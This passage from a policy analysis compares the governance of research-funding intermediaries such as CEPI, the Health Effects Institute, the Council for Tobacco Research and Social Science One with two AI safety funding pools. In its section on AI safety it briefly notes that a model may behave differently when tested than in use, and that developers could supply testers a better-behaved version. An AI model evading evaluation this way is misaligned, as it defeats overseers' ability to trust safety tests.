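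CEPI's scientific committee of 30 to 40 outside experts recommends which diseases to target, advises on calls for proposals and helps review applications, but has no executive power. Members declare their interests before each meeting, and CEPI excludes anyone with a conflict from the discussion and withholds the related documents from them (CEPI, 2023). The committee is deliberately large enough to function when conflicts exclude a few members from a topic. The Alignment Project has seven advisers and no published rule on when they must recuse themselves.

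Rules for the board are looser in one respect, because members must declare interests and try to avoid conflicts, but the board can authorise a conflict. It also recruits people with industry experience. MedNous' *CEPI appoints board members* reports the appointment of Luc Debruyne, a former president of global vaccines at the drug company GSK, and a director from the Gates Foundation. A board that spends hundreds of millions on vaccine manufacturing needs someone who has done it, but a person who serves "as an individual" may keep an industry's perspective.

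### Boards that give seats to more groups

Two larger health funds, Gavi and the Global Fund, chose boards that represent more of the people affected. Gavi buys vaccines for poorer countries, and the Global Fund pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The table shows their long-standing board structures.

| Voting seats | CEPI | Gavi | Global Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor governments and foundations | 4 | 6 | 9 |
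| Governments of countries that receive help | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Companies | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Civil society and affected communities | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| UN agencies, the World Bank and research institutes | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Individuals | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **27** | **20** |

The Global Fund's board has ten seats for donors and ten for recipients and civil society, with no independent majority to settle disputes. A motion needs two thirds of each group, so four members of either group can block it. This protects recipients from donors but creates more potential vetoes. CEPI's design keeps vetoes rare, but it reserves no seat for the people who will need the vaccines.

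### The dispute over access to vaccines

CEPI could fund a vaccine that poor countries can't afford. According to Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), CEPI's first access policy tried to prevent this with enforceable commitments on prices and intellectual property. MSF, a medical charity, helped set up CEPI, and its president sat on CEPI's board until 2018. CIDRAP's *MSF questions affordable access to CEPI-supported vaccines* gives MSF's account of how the policy changed. MSF worked with CEPI on revisions in summer 2018 and objected in October that the revisions were weakening the policy. In December the board adopted a revised version in response to industry dissatisfaction.

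MSF (2019) protested in an open letter to the board the following March. According to KFF's *MSF, CEPI Exchange Comments Regarding Access To CEPI-Supported Vaccines*, CEPI replied that its commitment to access hadn't changed, but that the earlier text was too prescriptive and had put off potential partners. The board stood by the revision later that month. In Devex's *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy*, an MSF adviser said the board's two-page response contained "zero detail".

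The companies got a weaker policy without needing a vote because they were the developers CEPI hoped to pay, and they could decline the contract. The earlier model of vetoes covered only contributors, but a grantee that nobody can replace has the same kind of power.

CEPI's defence might still have been right. Suppose three companies would sign under strict terms, with all of their doses affordable, and eight would sign under looser terms, with half of their doses affordable. If each company makes the same number of doses, the looser terms produce four companies' worth of affordable doses and the strict terms produce three. But if only five companies sign under the looser terms, those terms produce two and a half companies' worth, which is fewer than under the strict terms. Nobody could know the real numbers in advance, and the companies had an incentive to sound reluctant.

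CEPI now has a committee on equitable access, which reviews how well the organisation's internal controls work and can act for the board where the board has delegated authority, according to CEPI (2026). MSF had worked on a proposal for an advisory committee on access in 2018, so the critics may have got part of what they wanted, though it is unclear whether their letter influenced this.

### Speed and choices in the COVID-19 pandemic

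CEPI announced its first three COVID-19 vaccine projects on 23 January 2020, within two weeks of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome. It moved this fast partly because it already knew the developers. One of its original targets was MERS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, and it had been funding vaccine technologies that developers could adapt to a new virus.

The first three vaccines CEPI backed had mixed results. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March, and it became one of the most successful of the pandemic. The University of Queensland dropped its candidate in December because it could cause false positives on HIV tests. Inovio's vaccine was never widely used. CEPI later backed the Oxford–AstraZeneca and Novavax vaccines, both of which regulators authorised. It did not back the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine.

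One major success in three is a good return for early vaccine research, but CEPI can't take much credit for Moderna's vaccine. US government scientists helped design it, and the government paid for most of its development. CEPI's early money may have saved some weeks, but even that is hard to establish because a richer funder was ready to step in.

Access to vaccines went worse than the science. CEPI, Gavi and the World Health Organization led COVAX, a scheme to share vaccines fairly between countries. It aimed to supply two billion doses by the end of 2021, but didn't deliver its billionth until mid-January 2022. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, and India, which made many of the doses COVAX was counting on, restricted exports. A tougher contract between CEPI and a developer might have helped slightly, but it couldn't have stopped a government from keeping doses at home.

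Outside reviewers have examined CEPI at least three times. After a 2021 review that covered its response to COVID-19, CEPI (2021) promised to monitor risk more consistently, reconsider who oversaw its investments and how, and work more with poorer countries. One would expect such changes after an organisation has grown very quickly.

A second review covered only access. The reviewers read the agreements on vaccine development, manufacturing and supply, checked companies' filings to financial regulators and interviewed people, according to the report published by CEPI (2022). These sources are much better evidence than press releases. The reviewers recommended representation for civil society and for low- and middle-income countries, as Ravelo reported in *CEPI external review recommends civil society and LMIC representatives* (2022). The 2025 articles still reserved no board seats for either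 group, although individuals from poorer countries can win election.

The consultancies Itad and Market Access Africa carried out the third review in 2024, under an independent evaluation committee, and CEPI (2025) published it with a response from management. An organisation that commissions its own reviews has some influence over their scope. But neither AI safety pool has published any outside evaluation, and the Alignment Project's missing second round would be an obvious subject for one.

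### CEPI in 2026

CEPI is raising money for its third five-year plan, which runs from 2027 to 2031. It wants to develop vaccines against the most dangerous families of viruses, improve technologies that can be adapted quickly to unknown viruses, and keep laboratories, factories and regulators ready. The goal is to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

CEPI is well known and has a record of success, but it still has to keep raising money. In September 2026 Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom pledged $240 million towards the plan, according to CEPI (2026), just under a tenth of the $2.5 billion it is seeking. Norway's $106 million and Britain's "up to" $134 million account for all of this, so Ethiopia's contribution must be very small or not yet fixed. The European Union has committed €73.7 million for 2026 and 2027, which CEPI says keeps its annual support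 level.

CEPI is now responding to another epidemic. By 13 September, health officials had reported more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths from Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the more common Ebola virus, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. There was no licensed vaccine, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). CEPI is supporting five candidates. The outbreak shows that the world is still far from the 100-day goal, but trials will show which of the five work, which will be fairly clear evidence of how well CEPI chose.

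### What earmarking did to World Bank projects

Some statistical evidence from development aid supports CEPI's preference for general money. Donors used to give organisations like the World Bank mostly "core" money, which staff could spend as they saw fit. Earmarked money grew from almost nothing in 1990 to about half of such organisations' funding by 2020. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) examines whether earmarking made projects worse.

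The researchers examined 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four other development organisations had approved between 1990 and 2020. Evaluators inside each organisation had rated how well its staff designed and supervised each project, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 1 to 6. They then compared projects that had any earmarked money with those that had none, allowing for differences between countries, sectors and years.

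World Bank projects with earmarked money scored slightly lower than other projects, by about 0.07 points, but in a sample of about 3,100 projects, they cost around 1.5 times as much per year to supervise.

Heinzel and colleagues think paperwork explains both results. Each donor wants its own reports and evaluations, and staff who write them have less time for the project. Restrictions also make it harder to change a plan when local conditions change. Alternatively, donors may earmark money for difficult or politically attractive projects, which would go worse however they were funded.

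To deal with this, the team relied on donors' preference for some types of loan over others. They predicted whether a project had earmarked money based on how common such money was among loans of the same type in the same year. This method put the loss in performance at 0.47 points, about seven times the simple estimate. But it also implies that earmarking multiplies supervision costs by about 20, which is hard to believe and has an enormous margin of error. The simple comparison seems a better guide to the size of the effect, though it can't rule out that donors picked harder projects.

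There are other reasons for caution. The loss shows up in ratings of the World Bank's own work but not in ratings of whether projects achieved their aims. Among the other four organisations, only the African Development Bank had a statistically significant loss. Projects at the International Fund for Agricultural Development did slightly better with earmarked money, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

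The results also depend on how donors provide the money. Heinzel and colleagues found higher costs but no loss of performance when donors financed a project alongside the World Bank instead of paying into a trust fund that the Bank managed. These two arrangements are a little like a joint call and an earmarked contribution to a pool, so the finding slightly favours the joint call.

A fund deciding whether to accept an earmark should compare it with what the donor would realistically give instead. If supervising £1 million of grants normally costs £50,000, the World Bank ratio would raise that to £75,000. The extra £25,000 justifies asking the donor for unrestricted money, but not turning down the £1 million if the donor would otherwise give nothing. In the aid data, earmarked money mostly added to core money rather than replacing it. The donor's favoured subject could still end up no better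 off if other money moved away from it, an effect known as fungibility that the health-aid studies tried to measure.

If paperwork is the cause, a host could accept a restriction on the subject but refuse to write separate reports. For example, the Canadian contributors to the Alignment Project could support Canadian researchers without much harm if everyone used the same forms. The study doesn't test this because it didn't measure restrictions and reporting separately.

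### What carries over to AI safety research

No one seems to have published a prominent proposal to copy CEPI for AI safety research. People who want an international AI project more often cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model. The comparison with CEPI is still useful because much of CEPI's success depends on three things that AI safety only partly has.

CEPI funds vaccines, a definite product that people had been making for two centuries before CEPI existed. Some AI safety research also has definite products, such as the AI Safety Fund's tests for dangerous abilities or a monitor that catches scheming agents, but most alignment research doesn't. Nobody has built a highly capable AI system that is known to be aligned, so a fund that named its product now would be betting on a theory, as ARIA did with Safeguarded AI. The Alignment Project's 60 grants avoid that bet, but they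 make it harder to tell in five years whether the fund worked.

Regulators independent of both CEPI and the manufacturer use controlled trials to decide whether a vaccine works. AI safety has no equivalent regulator or trials for alignment. The UK AI Security Institute can find faults in a model, but a model, unlike a vaccine, may react to being tested, so one that passes may behave differently in use. The Tübingen team is studying this problem. The Institute is also best placed to judge whether the Alignment Project's research helps, but it hosts the project and chose the research.

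CEPI's target list is the easiest of the three to imitate, at least for misuse. A fund could rank the ways AI might help someone attack a power station or make a pathogen, and ask outside specialists to revise the ranking every year. For alignment, the Institute chose not to rank its research questions. That may have been wise, because COVID-19 wasn't on CEPI's original list, and it was CEPI's work on a related virus and on adaptable technologies that helped. An AI safety fund could similarly favour methods that work on many models over a test of one model that will be out of date when the grant ends.

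CEPI's articles also limit it to diseases where the market fails or doesn't exist. A similar clause would be valuable in AI safety, since companies have commercial reasons to pay for some of the research themselves. Reviewers would have to ask whether a developer would fund each proposal anyway, which the Alignment Project's criteria don't require.

The governance rules are easier to apply to AI safety than the science, because they don't depend on having a product. An AI safety pool could give votes only to current funders, let them vote only on its largest grants, and withhold papers from advisers with a conflict of interest. It wouldn't need CEPI's full governance structure. A committee of 40 experts makes sense for a fund of billions of dollars, but in a £27 million fund it would take up much of the time of the few people qualified to do the research.

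None of these rules would protect a pool from the pressure that changed CEPI's access policy. Research on frontier models often needs access that only the developers can give, so a company without a seat or vote could still oppose a publication clause by withholding that access. A host's best chance of resisting is probably to settle such terms before any company joins, and to have each company promise model access when it joins. CEPI tried something like this with its first policy and then gave way. But CEPI had to persuade companies to enter a market they didn't want, whereas AI developers are already building the models and some want credit for supporting outside research.

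## Case histories: intermediaries between an industry and the public

CEPI had to persuade companies to make something the public needed. A company that pays for research into its own products' harms has a different problem, because an unwelcome finding can cost it far more than its contribution. Several industries have funded such research through an intermediary. Two of the intermediaries described here failed badly, and another has kept the confidence of both regulators and companies for more than 40 years.

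### The Health Effects Institute

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and car and truck makers set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in 1980 to study how vehicle exhaust affects health. Each side had reason to doubt research funded only by the other. According to the institute's *HEI Sponsors*, the EPA and the industry typically provide balanced funding.

The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 11 living directors, many of them senior academics, and identifies none as a sponsor's employee. It doesn't explain who chooses them. The directors appoint the chair of the Review Committee, according to the institute's announcement of the 2020 appointment.

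Unusually, HEI has two scientific committees. The Research Committee chooses and oversees the studies. The Review Committee, which has no part in choosing them, judges the finished work, and HEI publishes its commentary alongside the results. In 2025 the committees had 11 and 9 members respectively, all from universities, and nobody sat on both. Both AI safety pools have described how they judge proposals, but neither has announced a separate committee to judge the finished research.

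Such a committee is fairly cheap. HEI spent about $403,000 on scientific review in the year to June 2025, or roughly eight cents for every dollar it spent on studies. At that rate, reviewing the AI Safety Fund's second round would cost about $435,000. Delay would be a bigger problem than cost. In March 2025, HEI published a study of air pollution during the lockdowns of early 2020. By then, a frontier AI model from 2020 would have been obsolete for years.

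HEI earned much of its reputation from one dispute. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported that the death rate in the most polluted of six American cities was 26% higher than in the cleanest, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. EPA relied on this study and a larger one using American Cancer Society data when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress doubted the results and wanted to see the data, but Harvard had promised its participants confidentiality.

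Harvard gave the records to HEI instead of to its critics. HEI appointed a new team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which checked the data, repeated the original calculations and then tried many other statistical models. In 2000 the team estimated the difference in death rates at 28%. It also found complications, including a stronger link between pollution and death among people with less education.

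The carmakers and EPA both took a risk by funding the body, because its findings might strengthen the case for rules that would be costly to the carmakers or undermine rules EPA had already made. Having both accepted that risk, they could not easily dismiss the findings.

HEI still publishes findings that a sponsor might dislike. In December 2025 it released a study that found oil and gas activity was the dominant source of air pollution around the sites examined in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado. The sponsors of HEI Energy, the programme behind the study, include ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Halliburton. Another study from the programme was more favourable to the industry, and suggested that Colorado's 2,000-foot setback rule for wells helps to limit exposures that could harm people living nearby.

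Funding for HEI's air pollution research has recently become less balanced between EPA and industry. EPA's grants for this research fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions to HEI stayed at about $5.3 million. If all the industry money went to air pollution research, industry's share of the combined funding rose from 55% to 70%, but the true share could be lower because some of the money may have gone to energy research. EPA still supplied more than half of HEI's total revenue of $13.3 million, but only because its payments for energy research more than doubled.

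HEI also spent $2.5 million more than it received that year. Its net assets have fallen from $10.6 million to $5.9 million in two years, and donors have restricted the use of all but $2.1 million of what remains. More cuts may follow, because EPA has proposed eliminating its Office of Research and Development, which HEI lists among its sponsors. NEHA (2026), an association of environmental health professionals, objected that Congress had already appropriated money for the office and prohibited the change. If EPA's contribution shrinks further, HEI could come to depend mainly on the industry, even if no company does anything wrong.

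Outsiders can at least see this happening, because HEI publishes what it receives from EPA and from industry each year. Neither AI safety pool publishes a comparable breakdown of its funding.

### EUGT and the monkeys

In 2007, Volkswagen, Daimler, BMW and the parts maker Bosch founded a European counterpart, the European Research Group on Environment and Health in the Transport Sector (EUGT, from its German initials). No government helped fund or control it. The toxicologist Helmut Greim chaired its scientific advisory board. Bosch left in 2013, and the three carmakers closed the group in 2017.

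In January 2018 the New York Times reported that EUGT had paid for an experiment on ten monkeys at the Lovelace Respiratory Research Institute in New Mexico. In 2014 researchers there had put the animals in sealed chambers and made them breathe diluted exhaust from a recent diesel Volkswagen Beetle or an old Ford pickup. The carmakers hoped to show that modern diesels were much cleaner. EUGT had also supported a study in Aachen in which about 25 volunteers breathed nitrogen dioxide. The Aachen researchers replied that an ethics committee had approved their study, which concerned exposure at work and had nothing to do with diesel cars.

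The public was angry mainly about the monkeys, and Volkswagen suspended its chief lobbyist. But the experiment also had a scientific flaw that no ethics committee would have caught. The Beetle that Volkswagen supplied contained the software the company used to cheat on emissions tests, so it released much less pollution in a laboratory than on the road. The scientists didn't know this. EUGT closed without publishing the results.

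An AI developer could mislead testers in the same way by giving them a version of its model that behaves better than the one it sells. Even an honest fund and laboratory might miss the substitution. A fund can reduce this risk by having researchers test the public version, which the AI Safety Fund's restriction to deployed models encourages.

HEI had used the same laboratory for a similar question. Lovelace exposed rats for up to 30 months to exhaust from a diesel engine that met the strict American standards of 2007, and HEI reported in 2015 that the exhaust had not caused lung cancer in the rats. The finding favored engine makers, and it was useful to them because HEI would have published the opposite result too. The American arms of Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler are among HEI's current sponsors. The character of the companies and the choice of laboratory therefore can't fully explain the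 difference between the two bodies.

### The Council for Tobacco Research

The Council for Tobacco Research (CTR), the tobacco industry's intermediary, had careful procedures on paper. Seven cigarette makers and seven related businesses founded it under another name in January 1954, promising smokers in newspaper advertisements that they would support research into tobacco and health.

*Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D* gives the fullest description of CTR's rules. It is written testimony for the tobacco companies by CTR's last scientific director, who was by then a paid consultant to what remained of CTR. According to the testimony, a board of outside scientists scored each proposal from 1 to 5 in a secret ballot, and the scientific director normally funded those with the best averages. None of the scientists had worked for a tobacco company, and several belonged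 to the National Academy of Sciences. Grantees could publish whatever they found. CTR sent annual reports listing its grants to the library of every American medical school.

Sixteen of the 43 scientists who served on that board held CTR grants while they were members. Members had to leave the room when the board discussed their own applications or others from their institution, and outside experts usually reviewed members' proposals. The recusal rule is more specific than anything either AI safety pool has published about its reviewers. Such overlap isn't proof of corruption in a small field. For example, HEI published a study in December 2025 co-led by a member of the committee that oversees its global programme, although the study came from a different programme.

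The cigarette makers controlled CTR from outside its grant reviews. They chose its directors and approved its budget every year, and until 1991 every chairman was a retired tobacco executive. McAllister conceded that the companies "in effect owned CTR" and could have closed it at any time, but insisted that they never used this power to direct the grants.

Even so, CTR would not fund work on cigarette design or on the comparative health effects of different brands. McAllister attributed this to antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may do together. In 1978 the directors also resolved that CTR could fund only projects its lawyer considered legally permissible. The lawyer, who also represented at least one of the companies, then reviewed some proposals for several years. He warned that research on the nervous system might look like product development. In one case, the chairman of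 the scientific board objected that he could see no possible relevance to antitrust.

The legal concern may have been genuine, but the rule on brands kept CTR from studying a question that mattered to smokers. Similarly, lawyers for a fund run by an association of AI companies might advise against a study that ranked the members' models by safety, and outsiders could not tell whether the advice was based on the law or on the members' interests.

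CTR also handled money for a separate set of "Special Projects" from 1966 to 1990. The ruling in the American government's fraud case against the companies, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006), discusses these projects under a heading about research "Directed by Defendants' Executives and Lawyers". *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a later Department of Justice brief summarising the court's findings, describes research financed through CTR and lawyers' accounts as calculated to produce favourable results. The companies then cited the scientists' conclusions as disinterested, without revealing who had paid for the research.

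Even if McAllister's account of the ordinary grants is accurate, it does not clear CTR. An honest grant programme would have been useful to the companies, which could point to its distinguished scientists while their lawyers ran other projects through the same organisation. A list of grants could not have exposed this. Much of the evidence came from internal papers released through leaks and lawsuits. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), for example, drew partly on documents from an anonymous source.

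The companies agreed to dissolve CTR as part of legal settlements in 1998. It had already stopped making new grants, but it paid existing grantees their full three-year awards early. In 2006, Kessler found the companies liable for a decades-long fraud, and an appeals court largely agreed in 2009 but excepted CTR and the industry's lobbying body because they no longer operated, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2009). *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* explains that Kessler's ruling also banned American tobacco companies from recreating such bodies in form or function.

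### Europe's Innovative Medicines Initiative

The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) focused more on the drug industry's needs than on the harm the industry did. The European Union and the drug companies' trade association, EFPIA, launched it in 2008 to address problems that slow drug development. Its second phase, from 2014 to 2020, had a budget of about €3.3 billion. The EU gave cash to universities, other public partners and small firms, while the large companies mostly contributed staff time, laboratories and materials.

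EFPIA and the European Commission each held half of the votes on IMI's governing board. Groups of companies usually developed the topics, which the board then had to approve. Academic teams competed to work with the companies, and independent experts judged their applications. This arrangement suited problems that no company could solve alone, such as finding better ways to predict whether a drug will damage the liver. But a topic that interested no company was unlikely to be chosen, because the companies had to supply half of the resources.

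In 2020 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and Global Health Advocates, used minutes and other documents from IMI to accuse the industry of having blocked work that might have helped against COVID-19. The companies had declined a 2017 suggestion from the Commission that IMI fund research on "biopreparedness", including better computer simulations and animal models that could give regulators more confidence when they assessed vaccines for emergencies.

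IMI replied that infectious diseases had been a priority from the start. It pointed to a €20 million project, begun in 2015, on preparing for diseases that spread from animals to people. It had also funded Ebola vaccine trials. IMI described the Commission's proposal as small in scope, so the critics had overstated the missed opportunity.

Both accounts can be largely right. The rejected research probably wouldn't have produced a COVID-19 vaccine any sooner, and CEPI had just started work on similar threats. But the episode shows that companies with half the votes could keep a public priority off the agenda. As in the theory of vetoes, they didn't need to suppress any findings, because nobody did the research.

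### Social Science One

Social Science One tried to avoid company money altogether. In April 2018, shortly after the scandal over Facebook data used by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford agreed with Facebook on a new way to study social media's effects on elections and democracy. Facebook would supply data, and seven American foundations, ranging politically from the Omidyar Network to the Charles Koch Foundation, would pay for the research. The Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit, would run the peer review.

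Facebook would have no right to approve papers before publication. A small group of senior academics would see what data the company held and help decide what to release. In return, they would not publish research based on that access. The design was stricter on these points than either AI safety pool.

The council announced grants to 12 teams in April 2019, but the teams couldn't start most of the work because Facebook hadn't delivered the data. The company said it needed time to protect users' privacy. This was difficult because it had to add random noise to the figures so that nobody could identify individuals, and European privacy law had just become stricter. That August the foundations gave Facebook until the end of September to provide what it had promised. Facebook released only part of the data by then, and the foundations withdrew from the programme.

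Facebook released a much larger dataset in February 2020, covering about 38 million web links that people had shared. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the dataset's figures didn't match others Facebook had published. The company admitted that it had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not identify. It apologised and blamed a technical error. Teams that had used the data had to redo their work or question their conclusions.

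The foundations controlled all the money, but that did little to help them. An AI safety fund would be in the same position if its grantees needed access to a model's internal workings and the developer kept postponing it. Promises of access therefore need deadlines and consequences for missing them, preferably agreed before researchers hire anyone.

### The bodies compared

In the table, "undisclosed" means the organisations have not published the answer. The AI Safety Fund's row uses the Frontier Model Forum's board because the fund has not announced its own board.

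| Body | Who appoints the board | Who picks topics | Is money committed in advance? | Can sponsors delay publication? | Who controls the data | What happens when a sponsor leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEI | Undisclosed in its annual report, which lists no sponsor's employees as directors | Its committees and staff, after consulting sponsors | Partly, through EPA grants and contracts | No | Researchers, though HEI can arrange a reanalysis | The others continue, but the balance shifts |
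| CTR | Cigarette makers | Scientists, within limits set by the companies and a lawyer; lawyers for Special Projects | One year at a time | Not for ordinary grants, by its own account | Grantees | The companies together could close it |
| EUGT | Its member companies | The companies, with scientific advice | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; the monkey results never appeared | Undisclosed | Bosch left and the others carried on |
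| IMI | The EU and EFPIA, with equal votes | Mostly companies, with the EU's agreement | Yes, for each phase | Yes, partners could object to protect their legitimate interests | The partners that produced them | The project loses that company's staff and materials unless others replace them |
| Social Science One | No company-appointed board; two professors led it | The professors, by agreement with Facebook | Foundations pledged money, but Facebook's promise of data proved unenforceable | No, but Facebook could withhold data | Facebook | The grant programme ended |
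| AI Safety Fund | The Forum's member companies | Four AI companies set the theme; its administrator widened it | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Alignment Project | No separate board; a government institute is the host | The institute's staff | Undisclosed, except for OpenAI's single grant | Depends on the project and its funder | Grantees own results under the government's sample contract; otherwise undisclosed | Undisclosed |

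Several familiar safeguards don't distinguish HEI, the trusted body, from the discredited ones. CTR had eminent reviewers, secret ballots, a recusal rule and grantees who were free to publish. Annual budgets don't explain the difference either, since HEI's income is also uncertain. A fund's peer review is therefore not proof of its independence, because CTR had peer review too.

The organisations differ most clearly in who can control them. The companies chose the directors of CTR and EUGT, and no outside sponsor could object. HEI gets money from a regulator whose interests often conflict with the industry's, and its directors don't work for either. IMI shows that a public partner alone isn't enough. The Commission and the industry had equal votes, so each could block the other's ideas. HEI reduces this danger by letting a scientific committee choose the studies.

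HEI also reviews finished research publicly, whatever the results. CTR's scientists judged proposals, but the companies and their lawyers could decide which results to promote and how to describe them. Published commentary by independent reviewers makes that harder, because readers can check exaggerated claims about a study against the commentary.

Access to research materials matters as much as control of money. Krewski's team had the original records, so it could settle a dispute between two hostile camps. Lovelace was given a rigged car, and Facebook's grantees received incomplete or faulty data. In each case, the quality of the research depended on what the owner of the materials was willing to hand over.

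Formally, the AI Safety Fund has moved towards the CTR model since Meridian closed, because the AI companies' own association now manages the grants. Nobody has produced evidence that the companies have interfered, and many of the grants could embarrass them. But CTR's defenders also said that the tobacco companies never interfered with its grants, and CTR's published records could not have shown whether that was true.

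The Alignment Project looks more like HEI, since a public body hosts it and companies supply part of the money. Outsiders can't check the balance between public and company money because most contributions are undisclosed. The project's advisers include a director of OpenAI, whereas HEI lists no sponsor's employee on its board or its two main scientific committees.

### Why five cases can't prove cause

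People still discuss these five bodies because they succeeded or failed conspicuously, while hundreds of quieter research associations have left little record, so the five are not a random sample. It is also easy to pick out a feature as important once one knows the outcome.

Chance alone can produce a convincing pattern. Suppose someone sorts five bodies into successes and failures, then looks for a yes-or-no feature that divides them exactly the same way. A feature assigned by coin toss would do so one time in 16, counting matches in either direction. Someone who checked 20 unrelated features would have a 72% chance of finding at least one match.

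Differences in regulation could also explain the different outcomes. EPA could regulate exhaust whether or not the carmakers cooperated, so they had good reason to support research that the agency would believe. The American tobacco industry faced no comparable federal regulator of cigarettes until 2009, and it gained from keeping the science in doubt. Perhaps a credible threat of regulation makes companies accept an independent body, and good governance follows. If so, copying HEI's committees without the threat might achieve little.

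HEI and EUGT are the most informative pair because they shared sponsors, a subject and a laboratory. But they worked in different countries, and Volkswagen was hiding a fraud at the time of the monkey experiment. A better study would start with every industry-funded research body founded in a given period and record each body's rules at the outset. Researchers who didn't know those rules would then judge how well each body's findings held up.
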